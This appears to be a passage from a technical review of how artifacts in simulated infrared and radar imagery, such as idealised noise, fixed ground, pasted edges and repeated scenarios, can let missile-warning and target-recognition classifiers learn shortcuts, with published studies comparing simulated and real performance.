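ASSET takes its default atmospheric values from standard atmospheres in MODTRAN, a program that calculates how air absorbs and emits radiation. MODTRAN's simpler predecessor, LOWTRAN, assumes that the air is the same in every horizontal direction, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024). If a developer leaves one standard atmosphere in place, every missile of a given type brightens in the same pattern as it climbs, and a classifier could learn that pattern. Humid or unusually dry air would change it.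 Atmospheric modeling can introduce large errors. *Validation of DIRSIG, an infrared synthetic scene generation model* traced most of the error in DIRSIG, another infrared simulator, to its models of surface temperature and of how radiation travels.

To save computing time, ASSET calculates the ground's brightness once per clip and builds each frame by sampling that still image at a slightly different offset. The ground's brightness therefore stays fixed throughout the clip, while clouds and inserted objects can move and change. A point on the ground that brightens by itself is almost certainly a target, unless the pixel is faulty. A classifier can learn that any isolated change means a missile, which works in simulation but produces false alarms over real fires, gas flares and sun glint.

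ASSET's clouds have mostly come from a single NASA picture of global cloud cover, according to *Deterministic Global 3D Fractal Cloud Model for Synthetic Scene Generation* (2024). The paper's replacement builds clouds from fractal textures, which repeat similar patterns at finer and finer scales, and bends them along real wind data. It uses four cloud classes, treats cloud surfaces as matte, and takes their temperature from a 1976 standard atmosphere. The simulated cloud tops had a similar spread of brightness to those in GOES-16 weather satellite images in three bands (visible, near-infrared and long-wave infrared), none of which is near the plume bands.

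ASSET simulated the optics by blurring each scene with a Gaussian, a smooth bell-shaped spot. Real lenses produce a central spot with faint rings and some distortion. The difference is barely visible on a broad bank of cloud, but the blur determines the entire shape of a point-source target in the image, so the classifier may learn to identify missiles by one exact spot shape.

ASSET also simulates sensor jitter, but it rounds each pointing error to the nearest sample of the background image. With five samples per pixel, the scene can shift only in fifths of a pixel. Two frames whose errors round to the same step have identical backgrounds except for noise, so subtracting them removes the scene completely. A real sensor rarely returns to exactly the same position, so subtraction leaves faint outlines of coasts and cloud edges. Simulated targets may therefore stand out more clearly than real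 ones.

The older ASSET model used a constant factor to convert the detector's electrons to whole-number counts. In the real camera that Fernandez measured, one count stood for 0.35 electrons at low signal and 0.79 near saturation, so a constant factor overstates the brightest signals. This affects bright targets more than dim backgrounds, so a detection model might use it as a cue.

Digitisation is harmless when the target and background go through it together, but adding a simulated target to an image that is already digital can leave a trace. For example, some sensors halve their pixel values to save bandwidth, and ground software doubles them again, so every restored value is even. A simulated target added afterwards would make some values odd. An analyst looking at the image would not notice, and a network that treats brightness as a continuous number might also find it hard to separate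 odd values from even ones. This trace may therefore be easier to find by inspecting the pixel values than by training a network.

Labelling comes last. The simulator records the target's exact position even when cloud or noise hides the missile. If such a clip is labelled "launch", the classifier can get it right only by using something other than the missile's light, so training on it rewards the use of artifacts.

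Automatic labels can also be wrong. In *Synthetic imagery for fuzzy object detection*, Khajavi, Moshtaghi and colleagues (2024) trained a fire detector on simulated flames. Their first 1,000 images used four virtual settings and gave relatively weak results, which they blamed on inaccurate labels and too little variety. For the second set, they used 48 settings and laid flat pictures of flames over finished backgrounds, which made the labels very accurate. However, laying a target over a finished background can easily leave a trace around it.

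### A target that is too steady

Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons in a pixel varies from frame to frame even when the scene doesn't change. This variation is called shot noise. The electron count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a background that averages 10,000 electrons per frame has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the variance.

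A real source that adds 2,000 electrons raises both the mean and the variance from 10,000 to 12,000. If a developer adds the same target after the noise step, the mean rises to 12,000 but the variance stays at 10,000, so the target fluctuates less than a real source of the same brightness.

A variance estimated from 200 frames has a standard error of about a tenth of its value, or about 1,000 here. The gap of 2,000 is about two standard errors, so steadiness is as strong a cue as the signature in the earlier two-cue example. A single clip gives only weak evidence of the pattern, but averaging over 5,000 training clips reduces the standard error to about 14, which makes the pattern easy for a training procedure to find.

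Steadiness would help little in detecting the target, because 2,000 extra electrons are 20 standard deviations above the background and stand out in a single frame. It would help more in separating simulated targets from bright clutter. A sun glint of the same brightness has a variance of 12,000 if it was in the scene before the noise step. A real missile has the same variance, so a classifier that has learned to identify targets by their steadiness would treat the missile as a glint.

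The cue is weaker for dim targets. If the target adds T electrons to a background of B and stays in view for n frames, the gap is roughly (T/B) × √(n/2) standard errors. For a target of 300 electrons with an SNR of 3, the gap is only 0.3 standard errors over 200 frames. The calculation assumes that the target stays in one pixel or that the classifier can follow it from pixel to pixel.

ASSET avoids this flaw by inserting targets before it draws the shot noise, so the noise reflects the combined light. The risk comes mainly from injecting targets into recorded images, which already contain their noise. Young listed such injection as one of three ways to obtain test data, alongside purely real and purely synthetic images. Drawing the target's electrons from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2,000 before adding them fixes the flaw. Because independent variances add, the total variance is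 then 12,000.

Young's description has a subtler problem, which is that the simulated noise is too low. As Young describes it, ASSET draws a random number of photons and then multiplies it by the quantum efficiency, the fraction of photons that free an electron. With an average of 10,000 photons and an efficiency of 0.7, this gives an average of 7,000 electrons with a standard deviation of 70. In a real detector, whether each photon frees an electron is also random, so the standard deviation is 84. Fernandez described a second random draw after the multiplication, which would raise the standard deviation to about 109. The code may differ from either description. The error affects targets and backgrounds alike, so a model could use it to detect launches only if the training set mixed simulated launches with real empty scenes.

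### Three groups of cues

These regularities are of three kinds: rendering regularities (which come from how the program draws the scene), idealised noise, and scenario conventions. In the table, "documented" means that a published source describes the regularity, not that anyone has found a missile detector relying on it.

| Group | Regularity | What a classifier could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
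| Rendering | Ground brightness never changes | Any isolated change is a missile | Documented in ASSET |
| Rendering | Gaussian blur | Missiles have one exact spot shape | Documented in ASSET |
| Rendering | Clouds from one global picture | Unfamiliar cloud shapes are suspicious | Documented in ASSET |
| Rendering | Abrupt edge around an injected target | An edge marks a missile | Documented for photographs, plausible for missiles |
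| Idealised noise | Target added after the noise step | Missiles are bright but steady | Plausible, avoided in ASSET |
| Idealised noise | No fixed pattern across detector columns | Pattern-free frames contain launches, if only launches are simulated | Documented in older ASSET |
| Scenario | A few fixed launch sites | Location decides the label | Plausible |
| Scenario | Ignition always at the same point in a clip | Only certain frames matter | Plausible |
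| Scenario | Random or reused flight paths | Missiles follow these paths | Documented option in ASSET |
| Scenario | One target in every clip | The brightest moving point is always a missile | Plausible |
| Scenario | Launches under clear skies, clutter under cloud | Clear sky means a launch | Plausible |

Users create most scenario conventions through their settings, so reading the simulator's code would not expose them. ASSET takes its cloud cover, location, date and time from a configuration file, and any setting a developer does not vary stays the same in every clip. The program can also generate random flight paths within limits on speed and acceleration. These paths are physically possible but may not resemble the flight of a rocket steering towards a target.

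ASSET lets users save a path and run it again, which is useful for comparing two sensors on the same event but less sensible for generating training data. If 5,000 clips share 20 paths, each path occurs in about 250 clips, and a random split will almost certainly put all 20 paths in both the training and the test data. The classifier can then score well by recognising paths, and the test cannot detect this.

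A programmer can fix idealised noise and rendering regularities once for all users, but scenario conventions recur in each new data set. That probably makes them the most common of the three faults, though nobody has counted.

### Uniform ground, pasted edges and generator fingerprints

Other fields have documented similar traces more thoroughly. SAMPLE, a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, contains about 1,300 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten kinds of target. SAR forms images of the ground from a moving platform. Each simulated image uses the same viewing parameters as the measured image it is paired with, so differences between the two come largely from the simulation.

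Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that SAMPLE's simulated ground is a uniform, randomly rough surface. Histograms of the average and spread of the clutter's brightness differ between the simulated and measured images. Radar simulators commonly use such simple ground because complex surfaces are hard to model.

The uniform ground in SAMPLE's simulated images is a flaw but not a shortcut, because it is the same under all ten kinds of target and so cannot help a network tell them apart. It can still make a network trained on those images fragile. When Kim and colleagues randomly varied the brightness and noise of the simulated images, accuracy on measured images rose, which suggests that the uniform ground had done some harm. But they also altered the targets, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to changes in the ground.

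Developers of object detectors often cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another. This leaves a thin border around the object and nowhere else, so the border tracks the label. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reported that these borders look subtle but substantially degrade detectors trained on them. The remedy was to train on several copies of each image that differed only in how the object was blended into the background. This raised average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones, by 8 points over pasting without blending.

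Later experiments gave similar results. *DeePaste* (2021) compared plain pasting, two kinds of blending, and a method that redraws the strip around the object, and found that detectors did better with the redrawn strip than without it. In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), plain pasting had the lowest average precision, 16.53. Three kinds of blurring did better, with little difference between them, and a mixture of all four methods did best.

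Plain pasting was the worst method by itself, but including it in the mixture did no evident harm, presumably because a border that keeps changing is not a useful cue. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured accuracy and did not check whether the networks used the borders. The extra copies may have helped simply by adding variety.

A point-source target has no outline, but injecting one into an image can still leave an edge. Suppose a program adds a Gaussian spot with a peak of 2,000 electrons and a standard deviation of one pixel, using a stamp five pixels wide. Three pixels from the centre, the spot should contribute 22 electrons, but that pixel is outside the stamp and receives none. Nobody could see this in a single frame with noise of 100 electrons. Averaging 200 frames reduces the noise to about 7 electrons, so the missing light amounts to three standard errors in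 each such pixel. ASSET blurs the target with the same optics as the scene and reduces the background's light where the target covers it, which should prevent a visible edge.

Image generators leave a third kind of trace. Many neural networks build images by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave a faint periodic pattern. Forensic researchers use such patterns to tell generated images from real photographs, and sometimes to identify the generator.

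Infrared simulation has also begun to use learned components. Steward, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET*, tested neural networks that take an image captured in one wide band and estimate how the ground reflects many separate wavelengths. They trained the networks on real satellite data and compared the resulting scenes with measurements from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument. It is an open question whether these networks leave a fingerprint. If they do, it would appear in the background of every simulated clip, so a detector could use it to predict the label only if the clips without launches came from a real satellite.

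### ASSET's deliberate flaws

Developers can reply that modern simulators don't produce clean images. ASSET, for example, deliberately adds shot noise, electronic noise, uneven sensitivity between pixels, dead pixels, permanently bright pixels and streaks. A classifier trained on noisy frames at least cannot treat noise itself as a sign that an image is real. How much more the added flaws help depends on how well they match real ones.

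Young and colleagues' 2017 validation, reprinted in the dissertation, used three instruments. The first was Himawari-8, a Japanese weather satellite. Some of its specifications were not public, so the researchers adjusted the unknown settings until ASSET's output matched one nearly cloud-free scene in southern Australia, then kept those settings for other scenes. When the starting picture was a Landsat image in a matching band, ASSET closely reproduced Himawari-8's pixel values. When the image came from a neighbouring band, the output looked right overall but its absolute brightness was wrong. The published comparisons cover single frames in three bands, none of them near the plume bands.

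The second was an ordinary digital camera pointed at a laboratory display. In each colour, the spread of the simulated noise was within 6 counts of the real spread, or 2.4 per cent of the camera's range. This is not a demanding test of the simulated shot noise, because the camera's settings imply that shot noise should be less than 2 per cent of the range even in a full pixel.

The third was a mid-wave infrared camera, the most similar of the three to a missile-warning sensor. The researchers recorded 850 frames at each of three exposure times, nudging the camera to create jitter. The simulated brightness values had roughly the same distribution as the real ones, and ASSET reproduced the jitter when the researchers gave it the measured offsets. Young's stated aim was to produce plausible, representative data rather than exact copies.

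These comparisons tested backgrounds and sensors. None included a moving point-source target, so they cannot show whether ASSET's targets differ systematically from real ones. ASSET's developers ran the comparisons themselves, which is normal for a first validation, but an independent one would still be useful.

### Matching averages

Fernandez provided the clearest evidence on whether matching average statistics is enough. A high-speed visible-light camera with its lens covered produced dark frames with a mean of 547.1 counts and a standard deviation of 151. The older ASSET model gave 547.5 and 154, and the improved model gave 547.6 and 155, slightly further from the camera on both measures.

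The improved model is clearly the better imitation, although the two summary figures favour the older one. The real frames contained a fixed pattern of stripes that repeated every 32 columns, apparently because each group of 32 columns shares a converter. The improved model includes these stripes. The older model's frames looked wrong because their variation was scattered at random, with no stripes.

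Shuffling the pixels of an image destroys the picture but leaves the mean, standard deviation and histogram unchanged. These statistics discard the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which a convolutional network uses. The network needs very little of this information. In a frame of 512 by 512 pixels, the standard error of the correlation between neighbours is about 0.002, so one frame is enough to detect a correlation of 0.01.

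A simulator can match many more statistics than these two, and each match removes some possible cues. *Assessment of 3-D noise methodology for thermal sensor simulation* separated noise into components across rows, columns and time, and found that the synthetic noise could still match a real thermal sensor's noise more closely. Fernandez also found the improved ASSET model generally inconsistent with the camera at low signal levels.

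Even a perfect match across whole frames would leave the most dangerous cues in place, because a distant missile occupies so few pixels. If the overly steady target in the earlier example covers nine pixels of a 512-by-512 frame, each with a variance 2,000 too low, the average variance over the frame changes by about 0.07 out of roughly 10,000. No comparison of whole frames would detect that difference. A developer would have to compare simulated target pixels with real target pixels of similar brightness, which requires recordings of real launches.

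## Missile detectors trained and tested only in simulation

In the open studies closest to missile warning, researchers trained their detectors on simulated data and tested them on more data from the same simulator. Such a test cannot show whether a detector has learned a shortcut. The studies are still informative because the researchers described their data in enough detail for readers to identify the conventions that training and test data share, and some compared their detectors with rules too simple to detect anything.

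### Guessing the centre pixel

For a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, Sinn (2019) trained networks on ASSET images to find moving point-source targets. It was an early test of whether such training would work. The targets were generic points, not missile plumes, and the simulator's settings list names the clips "Planes".

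In the first experiment, each clip had 16 frames of 32 by 32 pixels and contained one object, moving at about 1.21 pixels per frame. The network had to locate the object in every frame. Sinn trained it on 2,228 clips and tested it on another 558. The median error was 0.31 pixels, with the horizontal and vertical errors added together.

That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Sinn also calculated the error from always guessing the centre of the frame, which was 9.95 pixels. This trivial baseline ignores the image, so any success it has comes from the conventions of the data set. The network's much lower error of 0.31 pixels rules out that it had only learned where objects usually appear.

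Always guessing the centre of the frame gives an average error of only 9.95 pixels, which suggests that the way the clips were made tends to put objects near the middle. If objects were equally likely to be anywhere in the frame, the average error would be about 16 pixels. One likely reason for the lower figure is that Sinn generated 6,000 clips and kept only the 2,786 in which the object stayed in view throughout. An object that travels 18 pixels without leaving a 32-pixel frame usually passes near the middle.

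Comparing a network with the centre guess cannot rule out shortcuts that use the image. All 2,786 clips had the same background picture, so a network could memorise it and report whatever differed. Sinn argued that a sensor watching one fixed area would also record a single background. This is partly right, but the appearance of real ground changes with the sun and weather.

### From SNR 20 to SNR 10

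Sinn then made the task harder. Clips had 32 frames, objects could enter and leave, each clip had its own patch of background, and the network had to label every pixel as object or background. Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few pixels belong to objects. One network labelled 93.5 per cent of pixels correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every pixel background, which is essentially what it did.

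A better measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to objects, and recall is the share of object pixels that the network flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that flags pixels at random scores roughly the share of pixels that belong to objects, shown in the last column below.

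| Network input | Clips | Most objects per clip | SNR | Area | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at a time | 500 | 10 | 20 | 0.553 | 0.065 |
| 32 frames together | 500 | 10 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.065 |
| 32 frames together | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| 32 frames together | 3,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.878 | 0.017 |
| 32 frames together | 600 | 5 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

The drop from 0.900 to 0.083 occurred when Sinn trained the same architecture from scratch, with the same settings, on clips of dimmer objects with an SNR of 10. The new network learned almost nothing. According to the thesis, real video will contain objects with an SNR below 5. The good results therefore apply to objects that stand out at least four times as strongly as some that a real sensor would have to find.

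Processing 32 frames together raised the area under the curve from 0.553 to 0.900. This is encouraging because motion is part of a real missile signature, but a network that receives whole clips can also exploit the unchanging ground in ASSET's scenes. The 32-frame network also had three times as many parameters, which may explain some of the gain.

Sinn left the comparison with real data to future work. Sinn proposed obtaining a real infrared video, simulating similar objects in ASSET, training a network on the simulation, and comparing its detections with those of a conventional algorithm.

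### One target in every frame

Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023), in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*, worked on a much larger scale and explicitly had missile warning in mind. They used ASSET to generate 700,000 separate frames of 128 by 128 pixels, as seen from geostationary orbit. They discarded frames that had missing simulator output or a target outside the picture, which left 420,000. They used 161,000 of the harder remaining frames as a benchmark.

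Each target's difficulty is measured by dividing the brightest pixel of its own light by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels. This ratio accounts for clutter, while the SNR set in ASSET counted only hardware noise. The benchmark contains targets with ratios up to 25.

The team trained ten versions of existing networks for finding small objects, and nine learned the task. Those nine detected between 81.6 and 84.3 per cent of targets, with 0.020 to 0.166 false alarms per frame. They found nearly every target with a ratio above 10, but their detection rate fell steeply towards zero at ratios below 5.

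The false-alarm rates look low because the frames are small. A million-pixel sensor produces images about 61 times as large, so even the best network would raise about 1.2 false alarms per image. Software that links detections across successive images would have to remove most of them.

Every frame contained exactly one target, so the false-alarm rates also don't measure performance on empty scenes, which make up nearly everything a warning satellite records. A network could learn to flag the most target-like spot in each frame, however weak, and this would barely lower its benchmark score. Such a rule would be hard to learn for networks that judge each spot only by its immediate surroundings, but at least one of those tested, AGPCNet, also uses information from the whole frame. Testing on empty frames would have shown whether any network had learned this rule, and the team had some, since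 the frames it discarded included those in which the target fell outside the image.

Stumpp and colleagues did not test any of the networks on real imagery. They knew of a public collection of real infrared images but considered it unsuitable for satellite work. It had only 427 images, labelled by hand, from sensors working at different wavelengths, and its scenes and targets did not match any single application.

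Simulated labels avoid hand-labelling errors but can tie a network more closely to the simulator. In this benchmark, a pixel counted as part of the target if it received more than 2.5 per cent of the target's light according to ASSET's blur function. The networks therefore learned to reproduce the outline of a simulated spot. A second, much smaller network estimated the target's position within a pixel, with a mean error of about 0.08 pixels when run after one of the detectors. If a pixel covers a kilometre of ground, that is about 80 metres. Such precision depends on knowing how the optics spread light over neighbouring pixels, and the researchers do not list blur among the settings they randomised. Real optics that blur a point differently could make the position estimates less accurate even if the networks still detected targets equally well.

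### Radar returns from four formulas

Radar researchers used the same design earlier. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (Byl, Demers and Rietman, 2010) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to recognise objects above the atmosphere from their radar returns. The work received funding from the US Army's Space and Missile Command. The objects were cylinders, blunt-nosed cones, spheres and flat polygons, and the input was how strongly each one reflected radar as it turned. In the best experiment, the classifiers were 99.4 per cent accurate for cylinders, 95.3 for cones, 100 for spheres and 95.6 for polygons.

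Each of the four classifiers was for one shape and answered only yes or no. The four shapes were equally common, so always answering no would be right 75 per cent of the time, as Byl and colleagues pointed out. In an earlier experiment, every object started nose-on to the radar and the classifiers received only the first quarter of the recording. They scored 76.8 per cent for cylinders, 74.8 for cones and 76.5 for polygons, all close to that 75 per cent baseline, so they had learned very little.

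The fixed starting angle was a convention of the simulated scenario, and the researchers removed it in their final data set by starting each object at a random angle. However, they still simulated each shape's returns with a different formula, which had its own approximations, so a classifier could recognise the formula instead of the shape. One way to check would be to calculate a cylinder's return with the method used for cones and see whether the classifier's answer changed. The researchers also do not describe any noise in the returns. A sphere reflects equally from every angle, so its simulated return is perfectly constant, whereas a measured return would vary.

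### What the shared conventions allow

The table lists the conventions in these data sets that a detector could most plausibly exploit. Nobody has examined whether any of the detectors exploited them.

| Data set | Convention in both training and test data | Rule a detector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One-object clips (2019) | Same background picture throughout | Whatever differs from the picture is the object |
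| One-object clips (2019) | An object in every frame | There is always something to report |
| Multi-object clips (2019) | One SNR for all objects in a data set | Objects have one particular contrast |
| Multi-object clips (2019) | Objects never turn back or slow down | Objects follow smooth paths |
| Single frames (2023) | Exactly one target | The most target-like spot is always a target |
| Single frames (2023) | Blur not listed among the varied settings | Targets have one spot shape |
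| Radar returns (2010) | A different formula for each shape | Traces of the formula identify the shape |
| Radar returns (2010) | No noise described | A perfectly constant return is a sphere |

Other shared conventions limit the range of conditions in which the detectors were trained and tested. Sinn kept clouds and other atmospheric effects at nominal settings. The 40 multi-object clips whose settings appear in the thesis all fall between 9:00 and 15:30 universal time. These choices apply equally to pixels with and without objects, so a network cannot use them to locate an object, but it might still fail at night or under heavy cloud.

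Some design choices also removed possible shortcuts. Stumpp and colleagues used single frames, so their networks could not exploit unchanging ground or repeated flight paths. They also drew the targets' SNR from a continuous range of 1 to 750, so the networks could not memorise a few brightness levels. Sinn's set of 3,000 clips included 500 without any object, which trained the network on cases where it should report nothing.

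The results are weak evidence against one kind of artifact, an easily learned trace that ASSET leaves on every target regardless of brightness. If there were such a trace, the networks should have kept finding targets after their light became too faint to help, but detection in the 2023 benchmark fell towards zero as targets dimmed. Detection also collapsed at an SNR of 10 in the 2019 experiments, but this is weaker evidence because that network may have had too little training data. It had only 320 training clips, and the same architecture also failed at an SNR of 20 when it had 384 clips with fewer objects. Neither result is evidence against cues that fade with the target, such as an exact spot shape.

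These experiments show that the task is learnable inside the simulator. The images contain enough information for a network to find points that, according to Sinn, a person could not see in a single frame. This was useful to learn because failure on simulated images would have been a good reason to stop. The scores cannot be used to predict detection rates in orbit, and they do not reliably show which network would do best there. The nine networks in the 2023 benchmark differ by less than three percentage points in detection, and a change of data source can easily lower the detection rate by more than that. Newer networks would probably score higher on the same images, but their scores would have the same limitations.

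Some detectors are still trained and tested only in simulation. *Infrared Temporal Differential Perception for Space-Based Aerial Targets* (2025), from the Shanghai Institute of Technical Physics, proposes an infrared sensor that records only pixels whose brightness has just changed by more than a set amount. In simulation, a network combining this record with ordinary infrared images detected 99.31 per cent of aerial targets, which did not include missiles. The method suppresses whatever stays still, so its performance depends heavily on how realistically the simulated background changes. The researchers acknowledge that their findings rest on simulated data and plan to build a demonstration system to collect real measurements.

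### Measured data with a convention of its own

A model trained on real measurements avoids simulator artifacts but can still learn other misleading patterns. *A Radial Basis Function Neural Network Approach to Two-Color Infrared Missile Detection* (Chan, 2001) describes a small network for a missile-warning sensor carried on aircraft. Chan trained it on 2,000 examples of missiles and 10,000 of background, each a 3×3-pixel patch in two infrared bands. The network detected every missile in data it had not trained on.

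The missile examples came from one flight test over a weapons range in Florida, and the background examples came from other flights along the Gulf coast and over the Carolinas and Virginia. A detector could therefore use any difference between the flights to separate missiles from background, such as the scratches and dust that Chan noted building up on the sensor's filters over time. The hospital's metal token in the pneumonia X-rays created the same problem.

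Two features of the work make such a shortcut less likely. Chan gave the network a few measures of how the centre of each patch compared with its neighbours, rather than raw pixel values. These measures discard most of the differences between flights. Chan also ran the network over entire frames from a second missile flight. A network that recognised only the flight would also have flagged the ground around the missile, but Chan could eliminate false alarms by adjusting the threshold.

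## Detectors trained on simulation and tested on real measurements

Researchers can test a simulator more severely by training a network only on simulated images and then running it on real ones. The simulation-to-measurement gap is the difference between the network's scores on new simulated images and on real ones. The gap does not show whether missing variation, incorrect signature physics or reliance on artifacts causes it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing in the simulated images, retraining the network, and testing it on the same real images.

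The published experiments of this kind use vehicles, ships and drones instead of missiles. The best-controlled ones use real radar images from a public dataset called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). An airborne radar recorded ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers and a bulldozer, from almost every direction. The standard test set has 3,203 images, and a network has to identify the vehicle in each. The backgrounds in MSTAR images provide some clues to the vehicle's type, but a network trained only on simulated ground cannot have learned them.

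### Two simulators and one set of vehicles

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two simulators from the French company Scalian DS. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) They gave both simulators the same 3D vehicle models and surface materials, and trained the same kind of network on the output of each. During training, they randomly varied the image resolution, ground brightness, sensor noise and vehicle position in the same way for both.

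The older simulator, MOCEM, searches a vehicle's surface for a short list of shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates and the inside corners where plates meet. It calculates each shape's reflection from a formula, following the wave through at most three bounces, and leaves out reflections from any other shape. The newer simulator, Salsa, fires a dense grid of rays at the vehicle, follows each through up to five bounces, and adds up the reflections that return, but it can miss small parts that fall between the rays.

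Networks trained on MOCEM images identified 80.58 per cent of the real vehicles, those trained on Salsa images identified 86.35 per cent, and those trained on both sets identified 87.91 per cent.

The 5.77-point difference between the simulators is about 185 test images. If the images were independent, random sampling would give that difference a standard error of just under one point. However, neighbouring views of one vehicle are not really independent, and training also adds random variation. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) formed many ensembles from 50 networks trained on the same images. The ensembles' scores ranged from 74.43 to 76.24 per cent, which gives some idea of the variation from training. The 5.77-point difference is much larger than that 1.81-point spread, but the further 1.56-point gain from combining the simulators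 is smaller than it. The combined set also contained twice as many images, which may account for some of the gain.

So the way a simulator calculates reflections can by itself change accuracy on real images by several points. This does not prove that the MOCEM networks relied on artifacts, because they may have learned signatures that were correct but lacked the reflections MOCEM leaves out. An artifact could have served as a shortcut only if it differed from one vehicle to another.

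Errors in the vehicle models can leave such traces. For the 2022 study, the team used models from the internet, and the model of the BTR60 troop carrier had its rear spoilers too high. The simulated images therefore contained a strong corner reflection that the real ones lacked. Accuracy on real BTR60 images was only 59 per cent, and the networks may have relied on the false reflection. But accuracy was even lower, at 48 per cent, for the BRDM2 scout car, and the team listed no error in that model, so known modelling errors were a poor guide to where the networks failed. In the two-simulator study, which also used models from the internet, accuracy on both vehicles was close to 90 per cent or higher.

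In the two-simulator study, the combined networks mistook 20.4 per cent of T72 tanks for the similar T62. If either answer counts as correct for both tanks, accuracy rises to 92.14 per cent, so about a third of all errors were confusions between these two. This suggests that the networks were at least partly using the vehicle's shape.

Camus and colleagues also report similar results on a second real data set, with different vehicles and a different radar, which the team making the simulated images had never seen. They give no figures for these results. A blind test like this guards against tuning a simulator to a familiar test set.

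Checking one simulator against another can expose only the flaws they do not share. MOCEM and Salsa use the same approximations for how waves travel and reflect, the same simplified method for forming images, and, in this study, the same vehicle models. If these shared elements produced a misleading artifact, both sets of networks could learn it.

### The ground under the vehicle

Radar waves often bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return to the antenna, so the ground affects what looks like the vehicle's own signature. To measure how much the ground matters, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, generated the same 21,600 images with different ground surfaces, trained networks on each version, and tested them all on MSTAR.

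| Simulated ground | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.93% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.43% |
| Worst of nine rough surfaces | 82.34% |
| Best of nine rough surfaces | 86.42% |
| All nine rough surfaces, chosen at random | 86.5% |

Leaving out the bounces is a fault in the physics because it removes part of the signature. The flat ground is harder to classify because its reflections are both incorrect physics and a simulator artifact. It acts like a mirror, so the reflections are stronger and more sharply directed than those from a real field. They also depend on the vehicle's shape, which helps to identify the vehicle in simulation. Roughening the ground weakens these reflections, and it raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

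As far as the team knew, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so one simulated surface might have suited this test by luck. Training on a mix of all nine surfaces gave the same accuracy as training on the best single surface, and a developer could use the mix without knowing anything about the real field.

In tests on new simulated images, networks trained on one surface averaged 93.02 per cent on the same type of surface and 3.67 points less on the others. A developer could have discovered this weakness without real data. Networks trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.59 per cent in simulation but about 87 per cent on real images, so varying the ground still left a gap. The gap would probably be larger with ordinary simulated images, because the team had made the simulated test images harder by adding small disturbances designed to mislead a network.

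Another of their experiments shows the risk of judging simulated images by eye. With one ray per square centimetre, accuracy on real images was 85 per cent. With one ray per ten square centimetres, the vehicles looked almost the same, but accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent. With one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, it fell to 41.55 per cent. At that density the simulator missed much of the vehicle's geometry, so the fault was again in the simulated signature rather than a shortcut the model had learned.

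### How a close match flatters a simulator

In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on the simulated images in SAMPLE, the Air Force Research Laboratory's set of paired simulated and measured radar images. They used general techniques such as added noise, and the networks identified almost 95 per cent of the vehicles in the measured images. This result once seemed to show that the gap between simulation and measurement had nearly closed.

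In their 2022 study, Camus and colleagues explained why this test was easy. The laboratory had built its simulated images from models of the vehicles that the radar measured, and had used notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to match the vehicles' equipment. Every image showed its vehicle from a direction between 10 and 80 degrees, which leaves out head-on and side-on views. The laboratory had also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. Nobody could do this alignment in service, because choosing the matching image requires already knowing which vehicle the radar has measured.

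*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, a 2024 paper on fooling radar target-recognition networks, finds that the simulated and measured images in SAMPLE still differ in the average and spread of their brightness. It attributes this to limits in the electromagnetic calculations, the data processing and the imaging method. A developer would face much larger differences with an unfamiliar vehicle.

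Camus and colleagues then made the test slightly harder by using the measured images without the shift and adding versions of two vehicles, the T72 and the BMP2, with different equipment. The best result was 49 per cent. It rose to 66 per cent when they also moved the simulated vehicles around at random during training.

Later papers by the team describe this as a fall from almost 95 per cent to 66 per cent, which overstates it a little. The 95 per cent came from averaging several networks, whereas the 66 per cent is the average for single networks. The method that reached 66 per cent had scored 89.5 per cent as a single network on the original test, so the comparable fall is about 23 points. That is still a large loss, given that most of the simulated vehicles in the test still matched the real ones.

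The same techniques did even worse when the team trained on its own MOCEM images and tested on MSTAR, with vehicles seen from all directions. No method exceeded 27 per cent accuracy. All the networks had converged well during training, so their training results gave no sign of the failure.

Part of this failure comes from how the simulated vehicles were positioned. They were all centred in the same way, so a network could learn that a bright reflection at one exact pixel means a T72. Randomly shifting the simulated vehicles by up to five pixels in each direction, with the radar physics unchanged, raised a plain network's accuracy on real images from 23.5 to 43.1 per cent. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a convention of the simulated data, separate from any error in the signature, caused a large share of a gap between simulated and real performance. Some of the gain may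 have come from the variety that random shifts add, which can help a network in other ways than breaking its dependence on position.

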